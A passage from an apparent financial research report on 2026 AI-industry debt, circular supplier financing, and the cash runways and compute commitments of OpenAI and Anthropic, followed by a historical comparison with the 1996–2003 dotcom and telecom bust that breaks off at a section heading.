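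Oracle shows how this affects a large company with weaker credit. In July, S&P cut its rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Banks had lent about $18 billion for an Oracle data centre project in New Mexico and planned to sell the loan to investors, but in September buyers offered only 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Selling the whole loan at 90 cents would cost the banks $1.8 billion. 吳 attributes the low price to construction delays, Oracle's growing debts and doubts about the site's power supply. A bank that can't sell one loan has less room to lend to other borrowers.

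Even so, there was no general credit crisis. The Federal Reserve found that credit spreads on corporate bonds were still below their long-run median, and that investment-grade spreads had barely changed since its previous report. Morgan Stanley put the debt of most large hyperscalers at only 1.3 times their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and considered these companies largely insensitive to high interest rates.

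### How much AI companies borrowed

Published totals for AI-related debt issuance in 2026 range from $466 billion to over $680 billion. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) cites Bloomberg for Morgan Stanley's full-year projection of about $570 billion. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the two highest figures.

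| AI-related debt issued | Period | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|
| $466 billion | January to September 2026 | Morgan Stanley |
| about $570 billion | all of 2026, projected | Morgan Stanley |
| $599 billion | 2026 | a market estimate, source not named |
| over $680 billion | 2026, up to October | Federal Reserve |

Morgan Stanley's figures are consistent with one another. Minevich puts borrowing at nearly $236 billion by the end of May. Subtracting that, June's $113 billion and September's $23 billion from the $466 billion borrowed through September leaves $94 billion for July and August combined, or about $47 billion a month. This is consistent with 吳's statement that September's total was less than half of August's. To reach $570 billion for the year, companies would have to borrow another $104 billion in the last three months, or about $35 billion a month. That is about 50% more than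 in September but less than a third of June's record.

The Federal Reserve's total is higher because it covers different debt. One extra month can't explain the gap, since borrowing in October would have had to reach $214 billion, almost twice the June record. The Federal Reserve counts debt for "advanced computing", including some securities that companies sell only to large institutions, but leaves out other private deals. Neither total therefore includes all private lending.

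AI's share of the bond market also depends on the definition. Hyperscalers alone account for 10 percent of the world's investment-grade bond issuance, up from less than 1 percent in 2024 (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). The Federal Reserve puts debt for advanced computing at about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of 49 percent for AI-linked bonds, which probably uses a broader definition of AI. On any of these measures, AI companies can't assume that their debt will stay a small part of investors' portfolios, and many funds limit how much they hold in one industry.

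### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the clearest case of a borrower that investors no longer trust. Minevich reports that the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16 percent in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing the *Financial Times* and Axios, puts the yield on one of its unsecured bonds above 15 percent in mid-October. The yearly fee investors pay to insure against a CoreWeave default reached a record high on 5 November, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence data in Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

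Minevich also cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63 percent for the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. This figure probably reflects the same market fear as the 16 percent yield, which is about 11 percentage points above that of a government bond. Traders commonly assume that lenders lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default. An extra 11 percent a year therefore offsets a yearly default risk of 11 ÷ 0.6, or about 18 percent, and over five years the chance of default is 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63 percent. The true risk is likely to be lower, because investors also demand extra yield for the risk that the bond's price will fall further.

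CoreWeave has $72 billion in liabilities and operates 51 data centres. It leases many of those buildings for 15 years or more but sells the computing capacity on shorter contracts, to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If those customers don't renew, it will still owe the rent. This is similar to Millbrook's refinancing problem, except that the money is owed to landlords rather than lenders. Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032, which should limit the damage if a customer leaves. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's reaction irrational.

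The high yield mostly limits CoreWeave's growth, because few data centre projects earn enough to pay anything close to 16 percent. The company's existing fixed-rate loans cost the same as before, and a lender with a claim on particular chips would probably charge less than holders of unsecured bonds, who have no such claim.

Other builders need to raise even more money. Nebius, another neocloud, has raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion that its planned data centres require, and still needs about $200 billion. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion and has put its share sale on hold. It has signed contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, but has not yet completed a data centre. Together the two companies need $374 billion over several years, about two thirds of what Morgan Stanley expects all AI companies to borrow in 2026. Their projects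 are the most likely part of the buildout to shrink in a downturn, well before the hyperscalers run short of credit.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data centre campus in Ohio built for OpenAI. Minevich takes the figure from a CNBC report of August 2026. This guarantee is slightly larger than Alphabet's total guarantees for other companies.

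OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so its promise to pay rent for many years is weak security for a loan. Nvidia's guarantee of the lease lets lenders rely on a highly profitable company instead, so the developer can borrow more cheaply. OpenAI gets a campus where it can install more of Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would owe the rent just as it lost orders from one of its most important customers.

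Investors call a deal **circular** when the money a supplier invests in a customer comes back as orders. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 million of new shares in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 million of extra sales, but it has in effect exchanged chips for shares. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the laboratory would have bought the chips without the investment. The ECB criticises circular deals because they make reported demand depend partly on the supplier's own financing.

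In its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals made since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue, according to the summary in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). Suppliers and other investors were therefore promised about $1.47 for every dollar of financing. Stan adds that the companies that received the money hold about $320 billion of the debt, and that a handful of them account for most of the financing and the promises.

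If one of those companies got into trouble, its backers could have to lower their revenue forecasts and also lose money on the company's shares and debt. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", because the investment is worth least when the orders also disappear. In April 2026, the IMF wrote that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it listed a correction in AI shares and debt among the three main risks to markets.

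The losses could reach well beyond the companies that sign the deals. The investment firm Ares examined more than 100 data centre and similar financings from a single year and traced the risk in all of them to eight companies: Meta, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor who owns twenty AI bonds may therefore be less diversified than it seems. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the largest American banks' AI exposure at close to $1 trillion, including exposure to large technology companies, private credit funds and electricity suppliers.

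These deals have a reasonable defence. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, though this went badly for telecom equipment makers in the 1990s. A chip maker understands its customers' business better than a bank does, and it can find another user for the chips if one customer fails. Long contracts also give data centre owners a predictable income to borrow against. IEEE ComSoc adds that the hyperscalers' older businesses can support the debt even if AI pays off late. Chips that sell for $10 million may cost $3 million to make, so a chip maker paid in shares that turn out to be worthless loses $3 million rather than $10 million, unless it could have sold the chips to someone else.

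That last argument does not apply to Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which obliges it to pay rent in cash. The cost would depend on demand for the campus. If OpenAI left at the start and a new tenant paid 80 percent of the rent, Nvidia would owe at most about $21 billion over the life of the lease. If the only available tenant paid half, it would owe up to $52.5 billion. The defence therefore works well if OpenAI fails alone while demand for compute stays strong. In a downturn that hit all the laboratories, Nvidia would have to compete with landlords elsewhere for a new tenant.

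## AI laboratories: revenue, share sales and computing contracts

Landlords, neoclouds and their lenders need a few large tenants to keep paying rent. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most important tenants, and they pay with money from customers and from investors who buy their shares. If investors stop buying shares, a laboratory that spends more than it earns can keep operating only until its cash runs out.

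### The runway formula

The time a company has left at its current rate of loss is its **runway**:

**runway in months = cash ÷ monthly cash loss**

Larkfield AI, a hypothetical laboratory, has $960 million in the bank. Each month its customers pay it $100 million, and it spends $90 million on compute and $50 million on everything else. It loses $40 million a month, so its runway, the time until its cash runs out, is 24 months. If it doubled its monthly loss to build a bigger model, its runway would fall to 12 months.

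In practice Larkfield has less time than the formula gives, because investors offer very little for shares in a company that is three months from running out of money. Larkfield should start looking for buyers long before it reaches that point.

### OpenAI's runway

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) takes both figures from the technology publication The Information and notes that OpenAI once projected a $45 billion loss for 2028. The losses have therefore come two years early, and the 2027 forecast may also be too low.

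OpenAI does not publish its cash balance, but its share sales allow a rough estimate. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, and investors sent another $11 billion in November, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. At $3.75 billion a month, OpenAI used about $30 billion between April and November. That leaves about $103 billion if the March investors have paid in full, or about $68 billion if Amazon has not paid the $35 billion it made conditional. Any cash OpenAI had before the March round would add to both figures.

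| OpenAI's estimated cash, December 2026 | Runway if it loses $40 billion a year | Runway if it loses $80 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $103 billion | 31 months | 15 months |
| $68 billion | 20 months | 10 months |

The $80 billion column is a guess at what would happen if revenue fell short of expectations while computing bills kept rising. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be $188 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's current annualised revenue of about $50 billion. A loss of only $40 billion in 2027 is possible if revenue grows very quickly or if most of the payments come late in the period.

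OpenAI's losses are growing, but more slowly than its revenue. Its revenue rose by almost 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10.0 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.50 in the second quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, which uses no cash. Including it gives the $13.5 billion operating loss that the *Financial Times* reported.

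Outsiders have reason to be careful with the revenue figures. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, points out that the $50 billion annualised figure from October was $20 billion lower than the one OpenAI gave investors a month earlier. Annualised revenue is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year, so a small change in what a company counts can change the total substantially.

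### OpenAI's smaller financing round

In September 2026 OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and it lowered the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the smaller round was still open on 1 December. OpenAI now expects to list its shares on a stock exchange in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026.

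The round was probably smaller because OpenAI could not find enough buyers even at the lower price, although it may also have preferred to save some shares for the listing. The lower valuation alone does not explain the reduction. Selling $30 billion of shares at $1.25 trillion would have given the new investors 2.4 percent of the company instead of the 2.1 percent originally planned, which would have made little difference to the existing owners.

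The missing $10 billion would have paid for about three months of losses, so the cut did little direct damage. The $1.25 trillion valuation is still about 47 percent more than the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March. The timing of the listing matters more. In most of the cases in the table, OpenAI could wait until 2028 to list, but if it had $68 billion in cash and lost $80 billion a year, it would run out of money in the autumn of 2027.

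### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its shares in the same autumn, while AI shares were falling, and found many more buyers. It priced them at $83 each on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The valuation still disappointed people who had expected the $2 trillion discussed earlier.

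The public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore received $117.6 billion before fees. About 22 percent came from companies in its supply chain, so some of that money will return to them as orders, as in the circular deals that worry the IMF. But the other 78 percent came from the public offering, at a time when investors could easily have stayed away.

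The share price then moved wildly:

| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| 19 November, first day | opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| 20 November | closed at $88.91 |
| Following week | fell as low as $73.85 |
| 30 November | closed at $106.45 |
| 3 December | $119.68 |

*Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) describes the second-day fall as part of a rout in technology shares. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the late November low, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives the latest price. At $119.68, the shares were 44 percent above the offer price.

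The amount a company raises by selling shares depends heavily on timing. Anthropic sold about 1.42 billion shares. At $73.85 each, they would have brought in $105 billion, $13 billion less than it received. At $119.68, they would have brought in $170 billion. The late November fall cost Anthropic nothing because it already had the money. A longer fall would affect its next share sale and employees who receive part of their pay in shares.

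### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic lost no cash in the first half of 2026, so the runway formula gives no date when its money would run out. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion and its capital expenditure was $482 million. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. In its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the charitable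 charges and share-based pay, it earned 15 cents on each dollar of revenue, down from 19 cents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter.

Long contracts protect Anthropic from the high price of short-term compute, but it has agreed to pay about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due by September 2027, another $377.7 billion by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. The first year's payments average $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

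Anthropic had $146.6 billion on 30 September in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. The listing raised this to about $264 billion. Suppose it can raise nothing more. Suppose also that it pays only for compute already under contract, in even instalments within each period, and that its other costs stay at $5.0 billion a quarter, as in the second quarter of 2026. How long its money lasts then depends on its revenue:

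| Anthropic's revenue from October 2026 | When the money runs out |
|---|---|
| Stays at $17.0 billion a quarter | after 2030, with about $20 billion left at the end of that year |
| Falls by 20 percent and stays there | mid-2030 |
| Falls by half and stays there | autumn 2029 |

Anthropic could pay its bills for about three years without new investors, even if it lost half its revenue. That is a much stronger position than OpenAI's. However, a credit facility from Amazon expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Any unused credit that depends on the facility would not be available for later payments, so the estimate is generous in this respect. Anthropic would still owe about $448 billion after 2030.

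Suppliers take on some of the risk. A separate company has borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips, Broadcom would bear much of the loss. Nvidia would be in a similar position if OpenAI stopped paying rent in Ohio.

### What a laboratory can cut

A laboratory under pressure can reduce its losses by cutting compute, but it can save much less than its total compute bill. Larkfield spends $90 million a month on compute, $60 million of it under long contracts and $30 million on short rentals. If it uses the short rentals for research, cancelling them reduces its monthly loss from $40 million to $10 million and extends its runway from 24 months to 96. If the rentals serve customers who pay $20 million a month, Larkfield loses that revenue too, so its monthly loss falls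 only to $30 million and its runway extends only to 32 months.

A laboratory can stop a training run overnight or postpone one that hasn't started. Anthropic delayed its next run in November 2026 for security and alignment reasons. But a laboratory that postpones a run must still pay for the chips it has contracted. It saves money only if it rents them to someone else or uses them to serve paying customers in place of expensive short-term compute. It would struggle to do either in a downturn that reduced demand for AI.

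Research is an obvious place to cut spending. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and only about $2 billion on running models for users. Running models probably takes a larger share now because there are more paying customers. A laboratory that gave up most of its research could look much healthier financially within a year, but it would then be selling an ageing model against competitors with newer ones. This would harm AI progress more than any other way a laboratory could survive.

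OpenAI could give its many non-paying users smaller models or fewer messages, and these limits would take effect within days. It would lose some future subscribers and part of its advertising income, which was running at about $1 billion a year in August. Alternatively, it could keep the users and show them more advertisements.

Cutting staff takes months and saves less cash than the staff costs reported in the accounts, because laboratories pay part of their wages in shares. A fall in the share price makes this worse, because employees whose shares have lost half their value may ask for cash or leave for a company that can pay it.

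Computing contracts are slower to change than revenue or share sales. Tully reports that Anthropic has seven large agreements worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70 percent of that total, so it has to pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the compute. Suppliers may still accept a delay, especially those that own Anthropic's shares and would lose both a customer and their investment if it failed.

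Anthropic has also begun to buy chips for data centres that other companies operate. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. When demand is strong, owning chips should be cheaper than renting them for short periods, and Anthropic could sell them or borrow against them in an emergency. But it would have to pay for them early, and a downturn would lower their resale price.

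### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceX's laboratory (formerly xAI) get their money from their parent companies, so they do not have to sell shares when markets fall. Alphabet's third-quarter advertising revenue was nearly twice the cash that OpenAI expects to lose in all of 2026.

The disadvantage of having a parent company is that it can use its chips and money for something else. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, and InterCapital puts Anthropic's agreement to rent compute from SpaceX at up to $45 billion through May 2029. Google and SpaceX are both renting capacity to a rival of their own laboratory. If cash became scarce, they would have good reason to keep a paying customer and give their own researchers less.

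Meta has no cloud business of that size, so outside customers are less likely to take chips away from its researchers. Its laboratory depends almost entirely on advertising income and on the company's willingness to keep spending it. That support can be uneven, as in October 2025, when Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division and raised its capital expenditure guidance.

SpaceX is probably the least secure of these parent companies. Its rocket and satellite businesses are much smaller than Google's or Meta's advertising businesses, and Tully describes its capital expenditure as mushrooming. So its laboratory is closer to the position of an independent laboratory, though the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX helps.

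### Revenue so far and revenue needed

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $18.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $27.0 billion in the third. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would soon replace investors' money. Anthropic is already close to covering its costs. In September it had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had the year before.

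Anthropic needs much of that growth to continue. Its computing contracts require payments of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In the second quarter, when it made an operating profit, compute costs were about 48 percent of revenue. For the contract payments to be the same share of revenue, Anthropic would need about $242 billion a year, 3.6 times its third-quarter rate. It would reach that level in mid-2028 if revenue grew by 20 percent a quarter, or in early 2030 if revenue grew by 10 percent a quarter.

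Either rate would be a sharp slowdown from the 144 percent growth of the second quarter and the 47 percent of the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks exponential growth may continue, but that the market may also be close to saturation, in which case Anthropic could struggle to honour its contracts. One slower quarter isn't enough to tell which is happening, particularly as Anthropic's rivals released strong models during it.

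The research firm Gartner's estimate for the whole industry is much more pessimistic. It estimates that AI needs $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to justify the investment and expects at most $3.6 trillion, or 42 percent of that.

If all AI revenue comes to $200 billion in 2026, an illustrative figure, it would have to grow by about 67 percent a year to total $3.6 trillion from 2026 to 2030. To total $8.5 trillion, it would have to grow by about 120 percent a year and pass $4.6 trillion in 2030 alone. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 77 percent in the past year, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 1,127 percent from a much smaller base. Growth of 120 percent is therefore possible for a year or two, but four years of it would be extraordinary.

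Total revenue of $3.6 trillion from 2026 through 2030 would be a poor result for investors, but not necessarily a disaster. Suppose companies spend $0.8 trillion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in each of the next four years, for a total of $6 trillion. If everything lasts six years, depreciation through 2030 would be about $2.8 trillion, with the other $3.2 trillion falling in later years. Revenue of $3.6 trillion would cover the depreciation and leave $0.8 trillion for five years of electricity, staff, research and interest. That is almost certainly too little, but companies would still own equipment with several years of use left.

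The revenue AI needs also depends on how much companies build. If they saw in 2028 that revenue was heading for $3.6 trillion, they would order fewer chips and have less to earn back. Gartner's gap could therefore close through lower spending as well as higher revenue. Anthropic might even pay all its bills in that case, because its revenue needs to cover only its own costs, not a good return for everyone who built a data centre.

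## The dotcom and telecom bust, 1996 to 2003

In the late 1990s, telecom companies spent far more than they earned because they expected demand to grow hugely. People often cite their collapse as a precedent for AI, usually together with the failure of internet start-ups such as Pets.com. The two collapses overlapped but had different causes. The start-ups funded themselves by selling shares and ran out of cash when investors stopped buying. The telecom carriers, which sell phone and data connections, had borrowed to lay optical fibre and could not repay their lenders.

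Dotcom and telecom shares fell together. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not return to its peak until 2015.

### Internet start-ups

Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, invested nearly $18 billion outside health care in 1998 and nearly $98 billion in 2000, according to Doms's Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. In 2002 they invested only about $16 billion. A start-up that lost money every month could not survive that drop in funding for long. Pets.com listed its shares in February 2000 and closed that November.

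But the start-ups' failure explains little of the fall in technology spending. Doms assumes that they spent 5 percent of their venture money on computers, software and communications equipment. In that case, their failure would account for about 7.5 percent of the fall in American business spending on such technology between 2000 and 2002. A second estimate, based on employment, puts their share at 13 percent. The 5 percent figure is a guess, but even if it were three times as high, the start-ups' failure would explain less than a quarter of the fall.

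The carriers contributed much more to the decline. Doms estimates that they cut their technology spending by $22 billion in 2001, more than two thirds of the total decrease, and caused nearly all of the further decline in 2002.

### From deregulation to default

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American local phone service to competition. New companies could rent lines from the old local monopolies and sell services to the same customers. Others built fibre networks between cities to carry the traffic they expected.

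Those expectations were far too high. Internet traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and executives kept repeating that rate after growth had slowed. Doubling every four months multiplies traffic by 4,096 in four years. Doms puts the actual rate at about one doubling a year, which multiplies it by 16 over the same period. A carrier that believed the forecast would have planned for 256 times the actual traffic after four years.

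Many carriers planned for the same traffic. The United States had four nationwide fibre networks in 1990 and ten in 2000, and the length of its fibre routes more than doubled between 1996 and 2000. The number of long-distance carriers serving Chicago rose from about five in 1990 to twenty. Gerena describes how companies in Washington dug so many trenches beside one another's cables that the mayor temporarily banned the work. Each company hoped to win customers by finishing first, so a rival's plans were a reason to build faster.

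Carriers paid for much of this with debt. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the industry's total debt at $650 billion in 2001. Equipment makers also lent carriers money to buy their products. By September 2000, Lucent, one of the largest, had promised its customers $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to 28 percent of its revenue that year. Nortel had promised $4.1 billion by the end of 2000, and Cisco had $2 billion available in 2001, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

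Better optics then made the oversupply worse. In the mid-1990s, a typical long-distance fibre carried one beam of light at 2.5 gigabits per second. A technique called wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colours of light through the same fibre, each carrying its own data. By 2000, manufacturers offered systems with 160 colours at 10 gigabits per second each, or 640 times as much capacity. Carriers could now add capacity by changing the equipment on a cable instead of laying another.

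With so much capacity available, prices fell. Carrying one more call costs almost nothing once a network exists, so a carrier with spare capacity will accept a very low price. Suppose a carrier has revenue of $100 million a year and pays $80 million in running costs and interest. If its traffic doubles while its price per unit falls by two thirds, its revenue drops to $67 million, leaving it $13 million short. Carriers could therefore go bankrupt while internet traffic kept growing.

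Telecom companies then began missing debt payments. They accounted for 13.3 percent of the value of corporate bond defaults in 2000 and 25.8 percent in 2001, more than any other industry (Gabriel (2002), in *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future*). Winstar, a carrier that Lucent had financed, missed about $75 million of interest payments in April 2001, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion (Gregson (2001), in *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*). Nortel had given $150 million of credit to another carrier, NETtel. After NETtel went bankrupt, the highest bid for all its assets was $21.4 million, or 14 cents per dollar of that credit.

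The equipment makers lost more from falling orders than from bad loans. American orders for communications equipment fell from $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001. Lucent set aside about $2.6 billion for losses on customer financing over its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years. Its annual revenue fell by $16.6 billion over the same period, partly because it sold some of its businesses.

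The carriers' own capital expenditure fell later than their share prices. It rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, the year the Nasdaq peaked. It then fell by about 25 percent in 2001 and by a further 46 percent in 2002, to $49 billion, almost back to its 1995 level. More than half of the total fall came in 2002, the second year after the share peak.

Economists disagree somewhat about how avoidable this was. McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, blames overly optimistic profit expectations for the surge of 2000. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, put more weight on new technology and regulation, which made the market very hard to forecast. Both explanations fit the traffic forecasts, but uncertainty alone does not explain why so many companies erred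 in the same direction.

### Global Crossing

Global Crossing was founded in 1997 to build an international fibre network and sell capacity to other carriers. By February 2000 its shares were worth $47.6 billion. It used its expensive shares to buy other companies, including the American phone company Frontier for over $10 billion.

In January 2001, Global Crossing sold Frontier's web-hosting business to Exodus, another hosting company, for Exodus shares worth about $1.9 billion. Exodus also promised to buy at least half of its future network capacity outside Asia from Global Crossing for ten years. When Exodus went bankrupt that September, Global Crossing lost both its investment and a large customer. Global Crossing's *Form 10-K* (2003) records that the company wrote off the shares entirely.

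Global Crossing also swapped capacity with other carriers, which made demand look higher to investors than it was. If two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity, both can report new sales although neither has gained any cash. The chairman of a congressional inquiry said that Global Crossing had reported $720 million of "cash revenues" from such swaps in the first half of 2001, and had arranged many of them only to meet its revenue targets (House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002)). Qwest, one of its partners, announced that it would correct about $950 million of the revenue it had reported from swaps.

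New capital became scarce in 2001, and Global Crossing cut its investment and about 3,200 jobs. In December its banks agreed that until mid-February they would overlook possible breaches of the terms on $2.25 billion of borrowing. The company filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002, when its shares were worth $273 million, 99.4 percent less than two years earlier.

Global Crossing's accounts showed more assets than liabilities when it filed for bankruptcy. CNN/Money's *Global files for bankruptcy* (2002) gives its assets as $25.5 billion and its liabilities as $14.6 billion, while CBS News puts the assets at $22.4 billion. But the accounts largely reflected what the company had paid for its network and acquisitions, rather than what a buyer would pay in 2002. Singapore's ST Telemedia eventually bought 61.5 percent of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued all of its shares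 at about $407 million. Creditors gave up most of their claims, and debt and preferred shares fell from roughly $11 billion to $200 million of debt, according to Converge Digest.

Global Crossing's network kept running during its bankruptcy, carrying more than five billion minutes of calls a month in 2002. After bankruptcy, the company had much less debt, which made it harder for carriers that still had to pay theirs to compete. Level 3, a rival, bought it in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt.

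### Amazon's bond sale

Amazon survived partly because it raised money just before the market turned. In February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, it sold €690 million (roughly $680 million) of convertible bonds. A convertible bond pays interest like an ordinary bond, but its owner can exchange it for shares at a set price. Amazon did not have to repay these bonds until 2010.

At the end of March 2001, Amazon had $643 million in cash and securities (Amazon (2001)). Without the bond sale, it would have had almost nothing unless it had cut costs earlier or found other lenders. Its share price had fallen by about 90 percent by then, so selling shares instead would have been very expensive.

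Some analysts thought even this money would not be enough. Suria (2001), in *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues*, predicted that Amazon would have trouble paying its bills later that year. He considered its working capital more important than its reported cash. Amazon collected money from customers before it paid its suppliers, so its cash could fall quickly if suppliers lost confidence and demanded earlier payment.

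The suppliers did not abandon Amazon. Its sales grew by 13 percent in 2001, to $3.12 billion, and it cut about 1,300 jobs. Its free cash flow rose from minus $170 million that year to $135 million in 2002 (Amazon (2003)). Suria's prediction was wrong, though the bond money had left Amazon little room for error.

Some companies that raised cash still failed. The online grocer Webvan raised $375 million by listing its shares in November 1999 but went bankrupt in July 2001, because it kept losing money on its expensive warehouses and deliveries. To survive, Amazon needed both the bond money and a business that could soon cover its own costs.

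### What continued after the crash

Businesses kept buying technology through the crash, and in some categories they soon bought a greater quantity than before. The table uses official statistics that Doms reports. "Quantity" adjusts spending for changes in price and quality.

| American business investment, 2000 = 100 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, spending | 77 | 83 | 104 |
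| Computers, quantity | 97 | 119 | 166 |
| Communications equipment, spending | 79 | 71 | 82 |
| Communications equipment, quantity | 82 | 76 | 89 |
| All information technology, spending | 83 | 84 | 97 |
| All information technology, quantity | 89 | 93 | 112 |

In 2001, spending on computers fell by 23 percent, but the quantity bought fell by only about 3 percent because computers became much cheaper. By 2003, businesses were buying 66 percent more computing than in 2000 for 4 percent more money. Lower prices did little to offset the fall in spending on communications equipment, because official prices fell by only 2 to 4 percent a year. Those statistics probably understate the improvement in fibre optics, so the quantity bought may have fallen by less than they imply.

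Investment in information technology as a whole recovered in quantity within three years, though dollar spending was still slightly below its peak at that point. Telecom spending clearly did not recover for more than two decades. American broadband companies invested about $102 billion in 2022, their highest total in 21 years, but still less than the $121 billion that carriers spent in 2000, even before adjusting for inflation. The two totals cover slightly different companies.

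Internet traffic kept growing quickly during the bust, and the number of high-speed internet lines in the United States rose from 7.1 million at the end of 2000 to 28.2 million at the end of 2003. Corporate spending on information technology research rose by 20 percent in 2001, to $56.5 billion, and Doms estimates that it fell by only about 4 percent in 2002. But the companies closest to the crash cut their research spending. Lucent, for example, reduced its research budget by about a third in its 2002 fiscal year.

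Much of the fibre stayed unused for years. Gabriel, an economist at the FDIC, a US bank regulator, reported in June 2002 that only about 2 to 5 percent of the country's fibre was lit, meaning connected to equipment and carrying traffic. The waste was smaller than this suggests. Adding strands to an open trench is cheap, so carriers deliberately laid more than they needed. Gabriel estimated that putting cable in the ground was only about 5 percent of the cost of bringing it into service.

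He also thought that broadband could soon turn the glut into a shortage. No general shortage came, partly because better optics kept increasing how much data each fibre in use could carry. Later companies made money using cheap capacity that the carriers' investors had paid for. Google bought unused fibre to connect its data centres, and YouTube, which launched in 2005, could send video to millions of people, which would have ruined a start-up at 1999 prices.

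### How closely AI resembles telecom

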